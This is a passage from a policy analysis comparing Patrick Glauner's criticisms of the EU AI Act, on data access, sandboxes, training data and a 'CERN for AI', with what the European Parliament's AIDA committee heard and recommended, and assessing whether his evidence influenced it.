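Two of Glauner's objections in 2021 were about companies having to show their data to the state. Article 64 of the draft gave market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, full access to the data used to train and test high-risk systems. They could also see the source code if they gave reasons and needed it to check compliance. Glauner thought the Commission would have to gather all of Europe's AI expertise to use these powers. But the draft gave the powers mainly to national authorities, which would examine individual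 systems.

Article 74 of the final Act still gives authorities access to data, but only to what they need for their tasks. They can demand source code only if checks based on the data and documentation have failed or proved insufficient. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets. These limits address part of his objection, though a company still has to trust the authority to keep its data safe.

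His second objection was that a company in a regulatory sandbox would have to share all its intellectual property, both data and AI, with the authorities. Article 53 of the draft, which he cited, did not require this. Under Article 57 of the final Act, the company and the authority agree on a plan for the tests, so they can settle in advance what the authority sees. Joining is voluntary, and the Act's confidentiality rules apply. Glauner also asked who would be liable if outsiders obtained the intellectual property. This was a fair question, because the Act does not say who pays if secrets leak from a sandbox.

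### What developers may use for training

Glauner has said much less about which data European developers may use to train AI. In his opening statement in 2022, he criticised the draft for demanding perfect datasets, which do not exist. He said a company that wanted complete data would even have to break the GDPR.

The draft did require training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Glauner's trade association made the same criticism more constructively in *Statement by Daniel Abbou on the AI Act* (Abbou, 2022), which called the requirement unrealistic and asked the Commission to support fair, well-maintained datasets instead of punishing developers for using older ones. The final Act requires data to be error-free and complete "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's purpose. Glauner had complained about similar wording in 2022, asking what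 "best possible" meant.

The conflict with the GDPR was narrower than he suggested. A dataset can be complete for its purpose without containing everything about everyone, and the draft already let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias.

Later in the hearing, a member asked him whether the AI Act needed its own chapter on data. He replied briefly that Europe needed more data and that the state should release more of its own. He also feared that the Data Act, then a separate draft law on sharing data, would force companies to reveal trade secrets. The final Data Act, which the EU adopted in December 2023, lets a company refuse to share a trade secret in exceptional cases if it can show that serious economic damage is highly likely.

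Glauner said nothing about training data at the 2026 briefing, but the two lawyers discussed it. Philipp Hacker said that developers could not easily train AI on sensitive data in the EU and be sure they were acting legally, even though medical AI needs health data. He supported an exception for training with good safeguards, but opposed a Commission proposal that would also have loosened the rules for using sensitive data once a system was in use. Christiane Wendehorst added that the EU's Court of Justice interprets "sensitive data" very broadly.

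Copyright is a separate obstacle. Wendehorst described a Munich court ruling, not yet final, that a developer had infringed copyright because its model could reproduce protected song lyrics. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, but copyright law determines what they may copy.

Glauner could have found some of his best evidence on this subject. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. After the GDPR, the European companies stored 26% less data and processed 15% less. They estimated that the law had raised the cost of data by about 20% on average. Companies that keep less data have less to train AI on, regardless of what the AI Act requires.

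### Bavaria's agenda and a CERN for AI

Glauner thought Europe would need more than lighter rules. In 2021 he recommended a European High-Tech Agenda with AI training for a broad public, better-targeted funding for joint projects between universities and companies, and a top research institution modelled on CERN.

Glauner offered Bavaria's High-Tech Agenda, which began in 2019, as a model. The state planned to spend €3.5 billion and create 1,000 professorships and 13,000 university places. His examples included AI degree programmes, AI centres in rural areas, and a project in which his own institute and the company EVOMECS developed AI for production planning. At the hearing he urged Germany's federal government and the other states to copy Bavaria, and to train people at universities of applied sciences as well as traditional universities.

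He works at one of those universities in Bavaria, so he knows the programme first-hand but also belongs to a group that benefits from it. He described what Bavaria was funding but did not show that the state had produced more companies or better products than others had.

He also told the committee that Germany had promised €3 billion for AI over five years but spent only about €300 million, and that the Chinese city ranked tenth for AI investment invested as much as the German federal government. He named no source for either comparison. Germany raised its plan to €5 billion in 2020, although planned funding is little indication of how much the government spends.

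CERN lets European countries share physics machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Large computing clusters are also hard for one country to afford. Glauner gave no budget or design for an AI version of CERN. His chapter cited a report of a European Parliament hearing where the idea had come up.

The EU has since moved in this direction, though nothing links its plans to his advice. In February 2025 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres and compared the project to a CERN for AI. Later that year the European Commission's *Eine europäische Strategie für künstliche Intelligenz in der Wissenschaft* (2025) set out plans for RAISE, a shared resource for scientists who use AI. Its pilot phase received €107 million. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in February 2026 that it would invest $175 billion to $185 billion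 that year, mostly in computing infrastructure.

A shared centre would help researchers who lack computing power, but Europe's greater difficulty is turning research into large companies. Glauner's joint projects between universities and companies, and the venture capital he asked for in 2026, address that problem more directly.

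## What the AIDA committee heard and recommended, compared with his evidence

AIDA shared Glauner's worry that heavy rules would hurt small European companies, but it recommended an AI law and he opposed one. Other witnesses had raised that worry with the committee six weeks before his first documented evidence to any parliament, so its members did not need to learn of it from him.

### The competitiveness hearing of March 2021

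AIDA held 30 hearings, according to Chiappetta. The one closest to Glauner's subjects took place on 23 March 2021, a month before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘AI and Competitiveness’* (2021) summarises what the experts argued but does not name them. Some of the opinions it collects conflict, and the committee did not adopt them as conclusions.

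Experts warned that over-regulation would affect start-ups and other small companies much more than large ones, which adapt more easily. Glauner later made the same argument. But the experts also doubted that narrow, American-style rules for each sector would suit the EU, and suggested "objective criteria applicable to different sectors" instead. Speakers from business wanted legal certainty above all, because without it large companies would not risk their research budgets. The committee also heard a suggestion, directly opposed to Glauner's view, that the EU could make codes of conduct mandatory so that investors would take ethics seriously.

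The missing names are probably in Science|Business' *Call for a ‘CERN for AI’ as Parliament hears warnings* (2021), which describes a European Parliament hearing at which speakers asked for one large AI laboratory modelled on CERN. The reporter placed the hearing on a Monday, which would have been 22 March, but almost certainly meant AIDA's hearing on the Tuesday. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, asked the EU to separate AI that deals with people from AI that deals with objects, and the working paper contains the same distinction. Volker Markl of TU Berlin complained that the cloud project GAIA-X had too many stakeholders to achieve economies of scale, which is also in the working paper. AIDA's chair, Tudorache, and its rapporteur, Voss, also spoke.

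Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish member of the EPP Group and a substitute on AIDA, called for the "CERN for AI" and wanted to put it in Europe's most competitive AI region. Marina Geymonat, head of AI at Telecom Italia, also wanted the EU to concentrate its money on one project. Khalil Rouhana of the Commission offered "lighthouses of AI research", in the plural, and promised that the coming rules would be proportionate.

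Several speakers criticised the GDPR. Sebastian Wieczorek of the software company SAP said that having to define a purpose for data and delete the data afterwards worked against innovation. Voss agreed that the GDPR could be a hurdle. Kay Firth-Butterfield of the World Economic Forum said that companies feared AI regulation, and the liberal member Nicola Beer asked for flexible rules. Science|Business quoted nobody who opposed an AI law altogether, and did not mention Glauner.

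### The data hearing and the members' questions

The hearing on data took place on 30 September 2021. This time the European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on AI and the Data Strategy* (2021) names all nine speakers, and Glauner is not among them. The first was Kilian Groß of the Commission, who would defend the AI Act in 2024 at a Bundestag hearing that Glauner also attended. Groß told AIDA that Europe needed data, computing infrastructure and skills to become a centre for AI.

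The others disagreed about how much more data would help. Jeremy Rollison of Microsoft feared that a few countries and companies would control most data, and wanted sharing to become common practice. Luis Paulo Reis of the University of Porto asked governments to open up their non-personal data, as Glauner did a year later. Walter Palmetshofer of the Open Knowledge Foundation wanted companies to share more too, and said civil society should not have to beg for it. Stefaan Verhulst of New York University's GovLab proposed partnerships in which companies, researchers and public agencies exchange data to solve public problems. Luisa Specht-Riemenschneider, a law professor in Bonn, recommended neutral trustees that would give scientists access to data.

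Thomas Bolander of the Technical University of Denmark thought better algorithms mattered more than larger datasets. Gemma Galdon of Eticas, which works on the social effects of algorithms, said public services were using low-quality systems built for consumer markets. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights warned that simply calling for more AI and more data could strengthen the big technology companies. Glauner feared that regulation could also strengthen them.

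Chiappetta analysed 42 statements by members in the transcripts of this hearing and the one on bias. She found that they saw AI as a source of innovation as well as risk, but generally distrusted it and wanted the EU to regulate it. Their questions were mostly about how to regulate it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green, worried about private companies taking over public functions, and Alessandra Basso, from the right-wing ID group, did not want facial recognition providers to check themselves.

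The most sceptical question came from Kosma Złotowski of the conservative ECR group, who asked whether a decision based on objective, well-structured data could be discriminatory at all. He questioned whether there was any harm to prevent, whereas Glauner argued that existing law already dealt with such harm.

Chiappetta criticised members for leaving terms such as "fairness" and "transparency" undefined, which she thought would make the rules hard to enforce. Glauner also complained about vague terms, but she wanted stricter regulation and he wanted less. She chose two hearings for their relevance to bias, so her results don't show how AIDA as a whole treated warnings about over-regulation. At the competitiveness hearing, members from the EPP and liberal groups themselves warned about over-regulation.

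### From Voss's draft to the final text

Voss presented his draft on 9 November 2021. The official version was 37 pages long and left out many recommendations because of a character limit. All the omissions were in the fourth chapter, on policy. He put a 55-page version on his own website and planned to table the missing paragraphs as amendments in December. The longer version, Voss (2021), *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age*, therefore shows what he wanted to recommend, including paragraphs the committee did not first receive.

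Progressive groups objected that the draft focused too much on international competition and presented Europe as inevitably falling behind, according to the journalist Bertuzzi (2022). The committee adopted a revised text on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Roadmap for artificial intelligence, Axel Voss’ report adopted in European Parliament committee*). Parliament approved the resolution on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions (European Parliament, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*).

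### Whether AI needs its own law

The committee agreed with the Commission that the EU needed "a risk-based legal framework for AI". In the text reprinted by the EPP Group, the committee asked for a horizontal framework and for regulations, which apply directly in every member state. Glauner opposed a horizontal law and welcomed competition between national laws. The committee accepted that different national approaches could help governments discover good practice, but thought that 27 sets of obligations would be a major obstacle for developers.

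Voss's draft was closer to Glauner's view. Voss wrote that "it is not AI as a technology that should be regulated" and that companies should regulate low-risk uses themselves. The committee changed "not" to "not always" and accepted that low-risk systems might need transparency rules. It also dropped Voss's proposal to exempt AI that one business sells to another, which he thought would help start-ups. But even Voss wanted legal safeguards for high-risk AI.

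The committee and Glauner agreed more on how to write the law. The committee asked for unambiguous definitions and wanted the Commission to check for overlaps with existing law before proposing anything new. It also wanted to protect small companies that cannot maintain large compliance departments. It recommended the OECD's concepts as a model for defining AI. Lawmakers later used them, but this did not satisfy Glauner.

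### Europe against the US and China

Glauner and the committee both thought Europe was behind in AI. The committee called the US the overall leader, said China was catching up quickly and found the EU "far from fulfilling its aspiration" of being competitive. But the committee saw the EU's early start on regulation as an advantage that could help it set international standards, whereas Glauner saw the regulation as a handicap.

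The committee and its members used very different figures for the investment gap. Warborn told the March hearing that Europe invested roughly €2 billion a year in AI, against €25 billion in the US. The committee put annual equity investment in EU AI and blockchain companies at about €1.75 billion, but total EU investment in AI in 2019 at €7.9 billion to €9 billion. The total includes public money and company spending that the equity figure leaves out. Europe is behind on either measure, but the gap looks far wider from the lower figure alone.

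Voss had called the technology race a "fight for survival" and warned that the EU could become a "digital colony". The committee removed both phrases from its introduction and warned instead that Europe might have to follow standards set by others. Voss returned to the colonial comparison in the plenary debate, according to Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022).

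The committee also changed Voss's explanation for Europe's weakness. Voss had listed over-regulation in some sectors and strict data protection among the problems for AI companies. In the corresponding passage, the committee blamed missing standards, delayed legislation and the unfinished single market. It still mentioned bureaucratic hurdles and overlapping laws elsewhere, so it did not dismiss Glauner's complaint, but it gave regulation less of the blame than he did.

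Acquisition figures in the draft count against his prediction of Chinese takeovers. Voss reported that American firms acquired 130 AI companies in 2020, EU firms 30 and Chinese firms three. These figures cover a single year and don't show how many of the companies were European, but they suggest that American buyers were the more immediate concern.

### Access to data

The committee agreed with Glauner on public data. It asked governments to release valuable datasets in formats that computers can read, "ideally free of charge". Voss's draft had "free of charge" without "ideally".

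The committee favoured voluntary sharing of companies' data under fair contracts and, like Glauner, wanted to protect trade secrets. But it also recognised that a small company may lack the bargaining power to get data through a contract. Glauner was concerned for the company that holds the data, but an AI start-up may well be the one asking for it.

The largest change concerned the GDPR. In his long draft, Voss called for a limited revision of the regulation to suit AI that learns from data. He wanted to replace data minimisation, the rule that organisations may use only the personal data they need, with "data sovereignty", under which people would decide how others use their data. He also proposed letting public bodies use personal data to train AI for the public good unless the people concerned opted out.

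The committee asked for authorities to apply the existing GDPR uniformly and have better technical expertise. This would address Glauner's complaint about weak enforcement in Luxembourg, but not his larger claim that the GDPR had strengthened American companies. The committee also requested a checklist for anonymizing data, the kind of practical help he later wanted for the AI Act.

### A joint European research centre

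The long draft proposed a single "AI lighthouse" as the continent's leading research centre, an idea close to Glauner's CERN for AI. Voss wanted the EU and its member states to invest about €1 billion a year in it for ten years.

The committee called for several "AI lighthouses", built on networks of regional centres, instead of the single lighthouse, and for sufficient funding instead of the €1 billion. This was the approach that Rouhana had described in March 2021 and Markl had criticised. A network lets more countries take part and uses existing laboratories, but it spreads the money more thinly than a single centre would.

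The committee agreed with Glauner on less controversial parts of his programme. It asked for more AI teaching posts, free online courses for the public and closer links between universities and companies.

### Whether his evidence influenced AIDA

Glauner gave evidence in May 2021 and Voss presented his draft that November, so the evidence could have influenced the draft. It would suggest influence if AIDA named Glauner, cited his work, or repeated a proposal that is distinctively his.

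Voss did not name or cite Glauner, even in the long draft, and neither did the committee in its chapters on competition, law, data and research. The working paper on competitiveness does not name its speakers either, so the omission of his name means little. The lack of a citation is somewhat more significant, because Voss credited outside sources in footnotes. For example, he cited DIGITALEUROPE, the Brussels trade association to which Bitkom belongs, for a figure on workers who needed retraining.

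Those texts also omit Glauner's most distinctive points: his program that computes a mean, his comparison with nuclear power plants and his Bavarian model. The committee explicitly rejected competition between national laws. Voss came closest to Glauner in a remark about liability in his draft, where he wrote that defining "product" too broadly might make it difficult to tell AI from other algorithms. Glauner had a similar worry about the AI Act, but Voss was discussing a different definition in a different law, and the committee deleted Voss's reason.

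The other similarities are weak evidence that Glauner influenced the committee, because many people were making the same arguments. If several witnesses warn that rules will burden small companies and a committee then repeats the warning, readers can't tell from the text who persuaded it. The German AI Association and Bitkom, trade associations whose views Glauner had cited, could have reached Voss without him. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers that the committee wanted to expand, had been promoting the idea of a CERN for AI since 2018.

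AIDA sometimes raised a point before Glauner did. In November 2021 Voss asked lawmakers to reconsider the demand for complete and error-free training data, and the committee later agreed that such data was nearly impossible to obtain. Glauner made the same complaint to the Bundestag in September 2022, after Parliament had adopted the report.

A private conversation with Voss or his staff could have influenced the draft without leaving any of these signs. If one did, other members undid much of its effect, since the final text was further than the draft from Glauner's evidence on the need for regulation, the causes of Europe's weakness, the GDPR and the research centre.

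The only documented link between AIDA and Glauner's evidence is a citation in his May 2021 paper. He cited the Science|Business report of AIDA's March hearing when he recommended a European institution modelled on CERN, though he may already have known of the idea.
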